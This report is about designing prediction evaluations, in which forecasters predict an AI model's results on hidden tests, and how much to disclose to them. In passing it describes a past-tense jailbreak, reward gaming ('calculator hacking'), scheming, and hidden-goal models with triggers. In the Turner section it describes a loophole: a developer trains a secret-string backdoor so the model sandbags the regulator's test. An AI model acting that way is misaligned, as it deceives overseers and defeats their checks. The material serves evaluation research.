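# How much to tell forecasters about a held-out test set when they predict how an AI model will generalise

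## Prediction evaluations and the choice of what to disclose

A prediction evaluation tests how well a forecaster (a person, a team or another AI system) understands an AI model. The forecaster receives the model's results on one set of tests, the initial evaluations, and predicts its results on a second set, the test evaluations, which the forecaster has not run. An organiser chooses both sets, decides what to tell the forecaster about the test evaluations, and grades the predictions against the model's actual results. The choice of what to disclose largely determines how much a good or bad forecast shows about the forecaster's understanding. A forecaster who is told almost nothing can fail despite understanding the model well. If the organiser discloses enough for the forecaster to write a close copy of the test evaluations, the forecaster can run the copy and report its score without understanding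 the model.

### Test scores and behaviour elsewhere

A model evaluation measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave. It might consist of arithmetic problems, or of job applications that the model rates while testers look for signs of gender bias. Each question or task is an item, and the score is usually the share of items on which the model succeeds. Testers mainly want to know how the model would behave on items they did not write, so the score is useful only as far as the model's behaviour generalises, or carries over from the tested items to others.

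A model's accuracy on new items is easy to reason about when they come from the same source as the old ones. Suppose a model answers 60% of 400 items correctly, and the 400 are a random sample from a large pool. Sampling theory puts its accuracy on the whole pool within about 5 percentage points of 60%, with 95% confidence. That estimate does not cover items from outside the pool. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) similarly argues that results support statistical predictions about tasks from the same set, but that it is unclear how much a capability shown in one context carries over to another.

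A distribution is a population of possible items together with their frequencies. Distribution shift occurs when a model is given items from a different distribution than its test items, such as longer problems or problems in another language. The 400 answers contain no sample from the new distribution, so a claim about it needs other support, such as a theory of how the model works or a trend across earlier results.

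Real use nearly always brings some shift. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the difference between results before deployment and behaviour after it the "evaluation gap". They cite a study of models that developers had tuned to sound warm. Those models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. They also cite researchers who got past safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* lists both shift and inflated test results as causes of the gap. As an example of inflated results, Bengio and colleagues describe multiple-choice questions that a model can answer by a shortcut.

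Even tests that specialists design to predict results on other tests can predict them poorly. In May 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote "precursor" evaluations for abilities it considered necessary for scheming, which is a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. In December it published evaluations that measured scheming directly. Apollo's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* reports that the first set predicted results on the second only weakly, though Apollo describes the analysis as less rigorous than a published paper.

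### Chan's proposal

Alan Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024) proposed testing directly whether people can bridge this gap. GovAI (2026), the AI governance research centre that published the post, dates it 9 April 2024. Chan credits an earlier post, Evan Hubinger's *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, with a brief version of the idea. Alex Turner's *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* contains a related demand that developers predict their model's outputs on validation prompts.

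Chan reasons that if a developer cannot predict how its model will do on further evaluations, it probably cannot predict how the model will behave in the world either. He splits the understanding of generalisation into knowing what conditions the model will encounter and knowing how its behaviour under those conditions will differ from existing results, and he concentrates on the second. This split helps explain why an organiser would describe the hidden tests to forecasters. The description gives them the first kind of knowledge, so that their forecasts can measure the second.

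His worked example is a hypothetical licensing regime in which developers need a regulator's approval before releasing certain high-risk models. The regulator is the organiser and the developer is the forecaster.

1. The regulator starts from the evaluations that the developer submitted and builds a set of test evaluations. These may contain more varied inputs but keep to the same category of task.
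2. The regulator places the developer in a monitored environment where it cannot run the test evaluations on the model.
3. The regulator describes the test evaluations to the developer in detail.
4. For each one, the regulator asks whether the model will succeed, yes or no.
5. The developer hands over its answers.
6. The regulator compares the answers with what the model actually does.

If the developer's predictions are little better than chance, the regulator has reason for caution and might ask for more evaluations, require closer monitoring after release, or block deployment until the predictions improve. Either party may run the hidden tests, but if the developer runs them, someone has to make sure it does not adjust the results to fit its forecast.

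The scheme depends on step 2. Chan wants the forecaster to succeed only by gaining some insight into how the model generalises, and he lists two groups of limits that might ensure this. An organiser can limit the forecaster's knowledge by giving only a high-level description of the hidden tests, describing only some of them, or providing fewer initial evaluations. An organiser can also limit the forecaster's actions by restricting interaction with the model, time, and computing power.

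The two groups trade off against each other, although Chan does not say so explicitly. His list of possible limits includes giving only a high-level description, but in his regulator example the developer gets a *detailed* one. The regulator can give this much detail because the developer sits in a monitored room without the means to run the tests. Without the room, the developer could use the same description to rebuild the test set.

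He warns that the limits must not be so strict that nobody could make accurate predictions even for a well-understood model. If they are, we can't learn anything about a forecaster from a bad forecast. Forecasters also need some mundane details, because scores can depend heavily on the exact set-up of an evaluation. Someone with a sound theory of the model may still predict wrongly because nobody mentioned a formatting rule.

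Chan leaves open how much to tell the forecaster, whom he calls the "actor". His unanswered questions include "How should we limit what the actor knows and can do" and whether anyone can forecast evaluation results without running the model. He suggests that developers begin with low-stakes internal trials in which they vary the time, information and computing power that forecasters get.

### Whether to forecast or simply test more

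Chan raises a serious doubt about his own idea. A developer unsure how its results generalise could skip the predictions and just run a wider range of evaluations. If the new results also look safe, the developer may be justified in trusting the model, even if a few of them were surprising. The doubt is stronger because the organiser of a prediction evaluation has to run the hidden tests anyway to grade the predictions, so forecasting is extra work on top of the wider testing.

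Prediction evaluations provide evidence about conditions that nobody has tested. Real conditions vary too much for exhaustive testing, as Chan notes, so at some point the developer stops testing and extrapolates. Two developers' models might pass the same twenty new evaluations, even though one developer predicted all twenty passes and the other expected six failures. The test results are identical, so only the forecasts show that the first developer's opinion about a twenty-first situation deserves more weight.

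Some quantities also can't be measured directly with a test of practical size. A behaviour that shows up once in ten million requests will probably not appear in an evaluation of ten thousand. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* reports that the risk from the worst queries followed a power law (a straight line when both axes are logarithmic) as the number of queries grew, which allowed researchers to forecast risk at the scale of deployment from evaluations orders of magnitude smaller. A forecast can also be useful without being precise. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) uses patterns inside small models to predict how they would treat unfamiliar inputs, and argues that flagging unusual inputs would improve evaluation even without perfect prediction. Forecasts can also be made before a test exists. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) treats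 predictions from a written task description as a coarse signal of which benchmarks to build first.

So the case for testing more is strongest when tests are easy to run and the model's eventual use is narrow enough to sample well, and it weakens as the range of uses widens. This does not answer Chan's second worry, that forecasting skill may hardly differ between forecasters or between models. If everyone predicts badly, that is worth finding out once, but repeating the exercise for each new model would add little.

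### Grading a forecast

When forecasts are percentages, the simplest measure of their quality is the mean absolute error. For each hidden test, take the difference between the predicted and the actual score, ignore its sign, and average over the tests:

mean absolute error = (|p₁ − a₁| + |p₂ − a₂| + … + |pₙ − aₙ|) / n

Here p is a predicted score, a is an actual score and n is the number of tests. A forecaster who predicts 70%, 85% and 40% when the model scores 64%, 88% and 52% misses by 6, 3 and 12 percentage points, for a mean absolute error of 7 points. An error of zero would be perfect, but it is unrealistic because the actual scores contain sampling noise. On a 400-item test, a forecaster who knew that the model's true accuracy was 64% would still miss the measured score by about 2 points on average.

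The measure penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, which may not suit a regulator. Chan points out that underestimating a dangerous capability can do society more harm than overestimating it. Penalising underestimates more heavily would give developers a reason to forecast high every time, so he suggests also grading their written reasoning, or watching for forecasters who consistently overestimate.

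To judge whether an error of 7 points is good, the organiser needs to know how hard the forecast was. That requires a baseline, meaning the error of a simple method that involves no understanding of the model. In his example, Chan takes 50% accuracy on yes/no questions as chance level, as for a coin toss, but this baseline can be too low. If the model succeeds on 90 of 100 hidden tests, a forecaster who always answers "yes" is right 90% of the time without any insight. Elsewhere in the post, Chan suggests a more demanding standard, an independent control group that knows little beyond the model's size and training compute.

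Forecasters in other fields have long known that simple baselines can be hard to beat. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012) recommends starting from the base rate, meaning the typical outcome in similar cases, or from the method currently in use. It describes a 1984 study by Schnaars of 98 annual series of consumer product sales, in which the naive forecast did as well as any of five other extrapolation methods. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. Researchers asked models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, and in some conditions gave them the exact evaluation questions. Even in the most generous arrangement the researchers could construct, the models' predictions did worse than "a prior that never consults the model".

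An organiser can also build the baseline into the score. For *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), researchers predicted how often models would give unsafe or sycophantic answers in unfamiliar domains, and graded the predictions with a version of R², a standard measure of fit:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the mean)

A perfect forecast scores one, guessing the mean of the hidden results every time scores zero, and anything worse scores below zero. Across 50 tests on unsafe responses, the median score was 0.67 and seven scores were negative. The baseline is fairly demanding, since no forecaster knows the mean of the hidden results in advance. The score is also unstable. When the hidden results barely differ from one another, guessing their mean is almost exactly right, so even a small error produces a very low score. Rob Hyndman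 and Anne Koehler, in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, describe a related problem with dividing each error by a benchmark method's error, which gives a quantity with an undefined mean and infinite variance. Reporting the forecaster's error and the baseline's error side by side, in percentage points, avoids both problems.

### Four forms of disclosure and a running example

Disclosure here means everything the organiser tells the forecaster about the test distribution, the population from which the hidden items come. It takes four main forms. The organiser can name only the axis of shift, which is the property that differs between the initial and hidden tests, such as length or language. A fuller disclosure describes in words what the hidden items contain and in what proportions. The organiser can instead show a few sample items and let the forecaster infer the rest, or hand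 over the generator, the program that produces the items, perhaps with its settings and the random seed that determines which items it produces.

An invented example makes these easier to compare. A model solves arithmetic word problems, and the forecaster knows that its accuracy is 96% on two-step problems, 93% on three-step problems and 90% on four-step problems. A typical three-step problem is "Mira buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils, loses 3, and shares the rest equally among 7 classmates. How many does each get?"

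The hidden test differs in two ways. Its problems take five, six, seven or eight steps, in equal shares, and half of them contain a number that isn't needed for the solution. A five-step problem might be: "A baker whose shop opened 15 years ago fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each, burns 8 rolls, sells 40, and packs the rest in bags of 4 at 3 dollars a bag. How much do the bags bring in?" The answer is 18 dollars, and the 15 is irrelevant. The forecaster has to predict one number, the model's overall accuracy on the hidden test, which is 64%.

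The natural baseline depends on what the forecaster is told. A forecaster who is told nothing about the hidden test can do little better than repeat the average of the known results, 93%, which is 29 points too high. A forecaster who knows the four problem lengths and their equal shares can extend the known trend, in which accuracy falls 3 points with each added step. This gives 87%, 84%, 81% and 78%, an average of 82.5%, which is 18.5 points too high. The remaining error could come from the irrelevant numbers, from a decline that steepens as problems get longer, or from both, and the overall score of 64% is not enough to tell which.

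## Forecasting from understanding and forecasting by simulation

A forecaster can come close to the model's 64% on the hidden arithmetic test by reasoning from knowledge of the model, running a simulation, looking up a published result, or guessing from base rates. The forecast is a single number, so readers can't tell from it which method the forecaster used.

### Four ways to reach 64%

Suppose the organiser has disclosed both the problem lengths and the irrelevant numbers. One forecaster reasons from knowledge of the model, having studied its mistakes and found that when a problem contains an irrelevant number, the model uses it in its calculation about 45% of the time, which spoils the answer. The known trend gives an accuracy of 82.5% on long problems without irrelevant numbers. With them, accuracy should be 55% of that, or about 45%. Half the test problems are of each kind, so the forecast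 for the whole test is 64%.

Another forecaster simulates the test by writing 400 problems that fit the disclosure, running the model on them and reporting its score, 66%. Someone else finds a published result for the same model on a public set of similar problems and copies the figure, 61%. A forecaster who has never looked at this model might remember that earlier models lost about 30 points on this kind of shift, subtract 30 from the known average of 93%, and answer 63%.

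All four are within 3 points of the truth, so the grade doesn't distinguish them. The difference between them shows when the organiser asks about something new. Suppose half the problems contained two irrelevant numbers instead of one. If the model's mistakes are independent, it ignores both numbers only about 30% of the time, so the forecaster who studied those mistakes can immediately lower the forecast to about 54%. The others have to run the model again, hope someone has published another result, or repeat the old average.

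An organiser can write new test items so that forecasters can't look up the results. Base rates are harder to exclude because forecasters already know them, so the grading has to account for them by comparing forecasts with a baseline.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared simulation with a base rate on real conversations at OpenAI. They took users' chats with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model, GPT-5.4, write the next reply. They used the share of replies that showed each kind of misbehaviour as the forecast of its frequency after release. The base-rate forecast assumed that each frequency would stay the same as for the previous model. Simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It did well when frequencies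 changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in 8 of those 11 categories. A test on which the new model behaves like its predecessor is therefore a poor measure of forecasting skill, since repeating the old figure is nearly correct.

Simulation can be badly wrong even when forecasters have access to the model. The largest error in the study was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. The simulated rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, while the real rate was 35.2. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that did not respond as they would in use. They estimate that a perfect copy of the environment would have cut the worst error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. The skill that simulation requires is therefore skill at reproducing the test conditions.

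### Predicting a network without running it

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows that reasoning about a neural network can be more than slow simulation, though in a very simple setting. The networks are multilayer perceptrons, basic networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights and applies a fixed function to the results. The task is to estimate one particular network's average output over random inputs.

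The usual method, sampling, is to feed in many inputs and average the outputs, which is pure simulation. Wu and colleagues instead start with a statistical description of the inputs, made up of their average, how they vary together and, for more precision, higher-order statistics. They calculate how each layer changes this description until they have one for the output, without running any inputs through the network. For a network n units wide and a small target error ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while their best method takes time proportional to n/ε². On networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, their methods beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

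These networks have random weights, so they haven't learned anything. Wu and colleagues work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose stated goal is to outperform random sampling at understanding the outputs of neural networks (*Competing with sampling*, 2025). In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC describes the result as an early step and expects extending it to trained networks to be much harder. Nobody can yet forecast a language model's arithmetic score this way.

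The method also needs an exact specification of the inputs. A forecaster who works from the model's mechanism needs to know the test distribution as much as one who simulates, so if the organiser withholds the details to prevent simulation, both have to guess.

### The argument against generous disclosure

The case for withholding details runs as follows.

1. The disclosure is detailed enough for the forecaster to write a faithful copy of the hidden test, meaning one on which the model scores about the same.
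2. The forecaster can run the model while preparing the forecast.
3. The forecaster can therefore get an accurate forecast by running the copy, without knowing how the model generalises.
4. An accurate forecast is therefore no evidence that the forecaster understands the model.

A forecaster who simulates the model may also understand it, but their score can't establish that. Suppose that 90% of forecasters who understand the model land within 5 points of the hidden score, and so do 85% of those who don't, because nearly everyone runs a copy. A forecast within 5 points is then almost no evidence of understanding, because forecasters who lack it do nearly as well. If nobody can run the model and the figures fall to 60% and 10%, the same result favours understanding by six to one, even though fewer of the forecasters who understand the model achieve it.

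Whether forecasters can write faithful copies from a description is an empirical question. Even if they always can, the argument fails when they cannot run the model. Chan's monitored room, described earlier, relies on this restriction, and an older proposal by Alex Turner takes it to an extreme.

### Turner's proposal

In *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* (2023), Turner proposed a test that developers would have to pass to get government approval. The government supplies a range of prompts, such as "In the year 2042, humans finally". For each prompt, the developers predict the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Their average error has to stay below a fixed limit.

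The developers see the whole test, so they have no need to copy it, but they may not run the model. Turner also bars them from using other AI systems as helpers unless they can predict those systems' outputs to the same standard. This stops a developer from giving the question to a similar model and passing on its answer. Each attempt uses new prompts, so nobody can look up earlier results. The error limit is meant to stop developers from succeeding with base rates alone. Turner accepts that general statistics of web text would help them somewhat, but he expects that getting below a certain error would require a real understanding of the model.

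So the premise that the forecaster has a faithful copy is true in the strongest possible sense, but the conclusion still doesn't follow. If Turner's rules could be enforced, a developer who passed would have shown a great deal, even after seeing every test item.

The drawback is that the task is hard. Turner thought that forecasters would probably fail without serious effort, even on a two-layer model with 6.3 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. If everyone fails a test, its results can't be used to compare forecasters. Turner considered starting with a looser error limit and tightening it over time. He also considered asking only for a coarser prediction, such as which algorithm the model would write in a coding task, but thought that would be far too easy. Most prediction evaluations fall between these extremes, since they ask for an accuracy or a rate over many items.

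Readers of the post looked for loopholes. One pointed out that a network consists of simple operations that are each easy to predict, so a developer could pass off a run of the whole model as a series of permitted helper steps. Turner wasn't worried by this version, but elsewhere in the discussion he agreed that the rule should be tightened to make developers predict any combined system as well as its parts. He took the same reader's second loophole more seriously. A developer could train the model to act stupid unless a prompt begins with a secret string, predict the stupid behaviour, pass the test, and use the string after approval. Restricting access to the model wouldn't prevent this, because the developer has changed the model to suit the test.

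Turner has since withdrawn the post. In June 2023 he dropped the claim that passing the test would be enough to justify deploying a powerful model. In March 2024 he added that he no longer endorsed the proposal, because he had realised he did not believe in deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might pursue hidden goals while pretending to share its developers' aims. He therefore saw much less reason to ban unpredictable models. His stated reason does not concern the design of the test, which is what matters for disclosure.

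### Disclosure and model access together

What a forecast shows depends on disclosure and model access in combination.

| | The forecaster cannot run the model | The forecaster can run the model |
|---|---|---|
| The organiser names only the axis of shift | A good forecast suggests understanding or luck. A bad one shows little, since the forecaster may have pictured a different test. | The forecaster can run many guesses at the hidden test but doesn't know which is closest. A good forecast reflects a mixture of testing and judgement. |
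| The organiser gives a full description or the items themselves | A good forecast is strong evidence of understanding if it also beats base rates. A bad one is evidence against it. | A good forecast may show only that the forecaster ran a copy. A bad one suggests that the copy was careless. |

Turner's proposal and Chan's regulator both combine full disclosure of the test set with no access to the model. This combination is the most informative, because we can learn from both good and bad forecasts. It is also the hardest to arrange. Anyone can run a model once it is on sale, so the organiser has to supervise the forecasters or collect their forecasts before release. A developer forecasting how its own unreleased model will generalise has access to it unless someone restricts that access.

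If an organiser can't control access to the model and discloses less about the test set instead, forecasting errors become harder to interpret. In the arithmetic example, a forecaster who is told only "longer problems" can run the model on long problems, measure its performance accurately, and still mispredict the test result because nobody mentioned the irrelevant numbers. That error doesn't show how well the forecaster understands the model.

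### Substitutes for the model

A forecaster who can't run the model may have something almost as good, although the table treats access as yes or no.

The most obvious substitute is a sibling, a model of similar design trained on similar data. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Evan Hubinger wrote that, if any method were allowed, "I could just train another similar model and see what it does", but that this would produce no further understanding. Suppose a sibling scores 70% on a copy of the arithmetic test and the target model scores 64%. A forecaster who reports the sibling's score misses by only 6 points without having learned anything about the target. A forecaster who lowers the figure to 65% because the target had less training with irrelevant numbers has used knowledge of the target to improve the forecast. If organisers can't prevent the use of siblings, they can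 run one on the hidden test and give forecasters credit only for improving on its score.

An earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, works in the same way. Its usefulness to a forecaster depends on how later training changed the model. A checkpoint from the last hours of training is, for most purposes, the target model. One from before the developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests could be an excellent guide to its arithmetic but a terrible one to its refusals. The GPT-5.4 results give some idea of how much a related model can help. Williams and colleagues found that the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5 from the preceding model in 9 of the 20 categories, so anyone with the old figures had a fair forecast in those categories without running the new model.

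Stored logs can replace either the test items or running the model, depending on what they contain. The logs in the OpenAI study supplied realistic user messages, as a detailed disclosure of the test might, but the researchers still had to run GPT-5.4 to find out how it would reply. If the logs contain the target model's own answers, a developer with a million of them can pick out the ones that resemble the disclosed test and count the successes. This amounts to a simulation using answers the model has already given. The organiser can't ban these logs outright, because the initial evaluations are a small log of the same kind, but can ask what other logs the forecaster holds and choose hidden tests that they don't cover.

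### A predictor trained on the model's behaviour

The hardest substitute to classify is a second AI system that has learned to predict the first. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) built predictors for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. A predictor reads the prompt, working and answer from one run of the target model and estimates, in a single pass, how the target would behave on related runs, without running the target again.

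The study covers two tasks. In rerun consistency, the predictor estimates the chance that another run on the same prompt would give the same answer. If 8 of 10 runs gave that answer, the correct value for any of the eight is 7/9, or 0.78, because 7 of the other 9 runs agree with it. In counterfactual sensitivity, the predictor estimates how much each piece of the prompt mattered. The researchers delete one piece, such as a sentence of evidence, and run the target again:

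sensitivity = (share of original runs giving the answer − share of altered runs giving it) / share of original runs giving it

Negative values count as zero. If the answer appears in 90% of the original runs and 30% of the runs without the sentence, the sensitivity is 0.67.

The main target was OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with published training data. The prompts came from three datasets: factual claims with evidence from Wikipedia, artificial logic puzzles, and mathematical word problems. Each predictor started as a copy of the target's weights plus a small component that outputs the estimate, and the researchers then trained both the copy and the component. For comparison, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two leading models at the time, made the same estimates from the same runs without any training on the target.

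The scores are rank correlations, where 1 means the predictor put every case in the right order and 0 means its ordering was no better than chance.

| Target and task | Trained predictor | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, counterfactual sensitivity | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| OLMo, rerun consistency | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, counterfactual sensitivity | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
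| Qwen3.5-2B, rerun consistency | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

For OLMo, the average advantage is small on counterfactual sensitivity and large on rerun consistency. However, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted rerun consistency slightly better than the trained predictor did on the Wikipedia claims, and no forecaster predicted it well on the word problems.

Levy and colleagues estimate that the predictor needs less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of the two large models. But training it requires running the target many times. They ran OLMo 10 times on every prompt, which makes 45,000 runs for the 4,500 prompts in the rerun task. The counterfactual sensitivity task used 5,628 prompts and needed 10 more runs for every altered prompt. With only one altered version of each prompt, that task would take more than 110,000 runs, and many prompts had several pieces to delete. Levy and colleagues describe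 this computation as a one-time investment.

A ban on running the model during the forecast would therefore not address the problem. A developer who brought such a predictor into Chan's monitored room would have a modified copy of the model and a summary of at least tens of thousands of runs. Turner's rule on helpers would exclude the predictor, unless the developer could also predict its output.

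The predictor is less of a threat to a prediction evaluation than it first appears, because it needs a run of the target on the prompt in question, and forecasters have no such runs for hidden items. The researchers also trained versions that were given only the prompt. On OLMo, these scored 0.57 for counterfactual sensitivity and 0.35 for rerun consistency, against 0.72 and 0.57 for the full version in the same comparison. A forecaster who had the hidden prompts, or good copies of them, could still get some use from a prompt-only predictor.

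### Whether the predictor understands anything

The predictor makes useful estimates for prompts that were not in its training data, so it can't only be retrieving the stored results of a vast simulation, as a sceptic might claim. If a person had watched a colleague solve thousands of problems, and could tell from a page of working whether the colleague would reach the same answer again, we would give that person some credit for knowing the colleague.

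A fairer test is whether the skill survives a change of distribution, which is what prediction evaluations are meant to measure. Levy and colleagues trained predictors on two of the datasets and tested them on the third. Without further training, the correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.65 for counterfactual sensitivity and were 0.24, 0.12 and 0.005 for rerun consistency. Going by the study's separate results for each dataset, these predictors did worse than both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in five of the six combinations of task and dataset. Some further training on the new dataset restored much of the skill, but that requires running the target on the new distribution, which a prediction evaluation is supposed to prevent. The predictors did better under a smaller change, and one that had seen no numerical claims from the Wikipedia dataset still beat both large models on them.

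By this standard, the predictor has some understanding of which parts of a prompt affect OLMo's output, but almost no transferable understanding of when OLMo will repeat itself. The study covers only three datasets, and Levy and colleagues make no claim about very different tasks, so a predictor with much broader training might do better.

The method is designed to produce a forecast without an explanation, so its user gets a number and no reason for it. A regulator who only wants reliable forecasts for new conditions might accept this if the method has a good record across several kinds of shift, but one who wants developers to know why their model behaves as it does should also ask for the reasoning.

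### Whether skill carries over to the cases that matter

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger doubts that skill at predicting behaviour on tests would carry over to the behaviour people most need to predict, such as a model turning against its developers when it gets the chance. This is his main objection, and it would apply even if every forecaster reasoned honestly and nobody simulated anything. Nobody can check directly whether the skill carries over, because some of those situations can't be staged. His example is a model that behaves well until it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Nobody is known to have found those factors, so testers would have no way to show them to the model.

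He pressed the point in the discussion under *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* with the example of a highly capable model that has a hidden goal and predicts web text only as a means to it. A developer could forecast its outputs by treating it as an excellent predictor of web text. The forecasts would be good for as long as the model kept predicting web text, and would fail as soon as it detected an opportunity to stop. Passing the test would show only that the developer could predict the model on the kinds of input available for testing.

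This is mainly an objection to forecasts about a model's goals. In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger says that behavioural tests are probably adequate for capabilities, but that judging whether a model is aligned calls for tests of understanding. Hidden goals pose little risk to a forecast of arithmetic accuracy. The more ordinary problem is that skill on one shift may not transfer to another, which an organiser can measure by using several shifts.

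Hubinger also argued, in a follow-up comment, that a test of understanding should concern the worst case and not be tied to one narrow distribution. Fully describing the hidden tests conflicts with both criteria, because it ties forecasters to one distribution and encourages them to predict the model's average performance on it. The organiser can reduce the problem by fully describing several quite different hidden tests and asking forecasters to predict the model's worst results as well as its mean.

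Turner replied that he had realistic cases in mind, in which developers predict a model's behaviour throughout its training and move on to larger models gradually. He did not think a model would plausibly learn the RSA-2048 example. He also suspected that predicting exact probabilities, rather than general behaviour, would force developers to learn something about the model's internals, though he was very unsure how much. As a harder test, he suggested asking developers to predict what the model would do after someone had altered its internal activity, where knowledge of web text would not be enough. Hubinger answered that a guess about which models are realistic is no basis for declaring one safe. Turner came to agree, conceding that many different algorithms could produce the same outputs within the permitted error and that 200 correct predictions might not be enough to tell them apart.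 He kept the test as one evaluation among many.

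## Why enough information to predict is often enough to simulate

A forecaster can reason from knowledge of the model or run the model on a rebuilt version of the test. Either way, the forecaster doesn't know exactly what the hidden test contains, so fuller disclosure helps. The derivation below is this report's own, not a published result. It compares an expert, who knows the model perfectly but not the hidden test, with a simulator, who knows nothing about the model but can run it. In this comparison, disclosure helps both by similar amounts.

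### The scores that a disclosure leaves open

Unless the organisers disclose everything about the test set, several test distributions will fit what they disclose, and the model would score higher on some than on others. Let H be the highest of those scores, L the lowest, and w = H − L the gap between them.

The expert can work out the model's score on any distribution but can't tell which one the organiser used. If the expert forecasts f, the true score could be H or L, so the error could be as large as the greater of H − f and f − L. The safest forecast is the midpoint, where both are w/2, and knowing more about the model can't guarantee a smaller error.

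The simulator writes one test that fits the disclosure, runs the model on it and reports the score. Apart from sampling error, that score also lies between L and H, so the simulator's error is at most w plus sampling error.

If an organiser wants experts to be able to guarantee an error of at most 5 points, the disclosure has to reduce w to 10. Anyone who can write and run a test that matches the disclosure can then guarantee an error of at most 10 points plus sampling error. The expert's guarantee is at best twice as good as the simulator's, however the organiser words the disclosure.

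In the arithmetic example, let the organiser say that the problems take five to eight steps in equal shares, and that between 20% and 60% of them contain an irrelevant number. On long problems, the model averages 82.5% without an irrelevant number and 45.5% with one. If a fraction s of the problems contain an irrelevant number, then

score = 82.5 − 37s

This gives 75.1% when s is 0.2 and 60.3% when s is 0.6, so w is 14.8 points. The expert forecasts the midpoint, 67.7%, and can't be wrong by more than 7.4 points. The real score is 64%, so the actual error is 3.7 points. A simulator who wrote a test with irrelevant numbers in 20% of the problems would report about 75% and miss by 11 points. But most people would choose a share near the middle of the range. A test with irrelevant numbers in 40% of the problems has an expected score of 67.7%, the same as the expert's forecast, and the simulator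 can reach this number without knowing why irrelevant numbers matter.

| What the organiser says about irrelevant numbers | Possible scores | Expert's largest error | Simulator's largest error, before sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.5% to 82.5% | 18.5 points | 37 points |
| In 20% to 60% of problems | 60.3% to 75.1% | 7.4 points | 14.8 points |
| In 40% to 60% of problems | 60.3% to 67.7% | 3.7 points | 7.4 points |
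| In half of problems | 64% | 0 | 0 |

Saying less raises both errors in proportion, so withholding details does not improve the expert's position relative to the simulator's.

### Typical errors

Guarantees describe the worst case. For the average case, suppose the expert and the simulator hold the same beliefs about which tests the organiser might have used, and that under those beliefs the model's score has a variance of σ². The expert forecasts the average score, with an expected squared error of σ². The simulator draws k possible tests independently from the same beliefs, runs them all and averages the results. Two errors then add up. The true score differs from the average of the beliefs, which contributes σ², and the mean of k draws also differs from it, which contributes σ²/k:

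simulator's expected squared error = σ²(1 + 1/k)

The simulator's expected squared error is twice the expert's with one test, 25% larger with four and 10% larger with ten. If every share of irrelevant numbers from 20% to 60% is equally likely, σ² is w²/12, or about 18.3. The expert's typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is then 4.3 points. The simulator's is 6.0 points with one test, 4.8 with four and 4.5 with ten, plus a little sampling error.

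A careful simulator can do better than this formula because a test score is an average over items. The simulator can write one large test instead of several, mixing the possible kinds of item in proportion to their likelihood. The model's expected score on that test equals the expert's forecast, so its actual score differs from the forecast only by sampling error, which shrinks as the number of items grows.

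### When the expert has a real advantage

The result assumes that the simulator can write suitable items, can run the model under the right settings, and reads the disclosure as the organiser meant it. It also assumes that the score is a plain average over items, so it does not cover forecasts of the model's single worst answer.

Arithmetic problems are easy to write, but some test items are too expensive or specialised for most forecasters to produce. Chan's example is a test of whether a model can help someone make chemical weapons, where the hidden items might cover different weapons from the initial ones. Few forecasters could write such a test, and a regulator would not want many of them to try. He also suggests changing the tools available to the model, such as web search, or the way its environment responds to its actions. A forecaster simulating that test would have to build the environment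 as well as write the tasks, while the expert needs only the description. OpenAI's largest errors with GPT-5.4 came mostly from environments that differed from the real ones.

The simulator's method also fails if the organiser can enforce a ban on running the model and its substitutes, or if nobody has trained the model yet. A developer deciding whether to train a larger model can rebuild a test and run smaller models on it, but then has to extrapolate from their scores, which requires a view about how behaviour changes with scale.

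Misreading is a different kind of failure because it can hurt both forecasters. The irrelevant number in the bakery problem is the age of the shop. A forecaster told to expect "irrelevant numbers" might picture extra prices and quantities, which would probably mislead the model more often than the shop's age does. The hidden test then lies outside the range of tests the forecaster had in mind, so neither guarantee holds.

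The same questions can produce different scores. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, separates two causes: the prompt and settings, which affect what the model writes, and the scoring rule, which affects which answers count as correct. The researchers scored answers from the original and standardised prompts with the same simple text-matching rule, then rescored the answers from the standardised prompts with a language model as judge. A simulator who copies the questions but guesses the scoring rule can therefore mispredict the score for reasons unrelated to the model's abilities.

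### Copies that rank models correctly but miss the score

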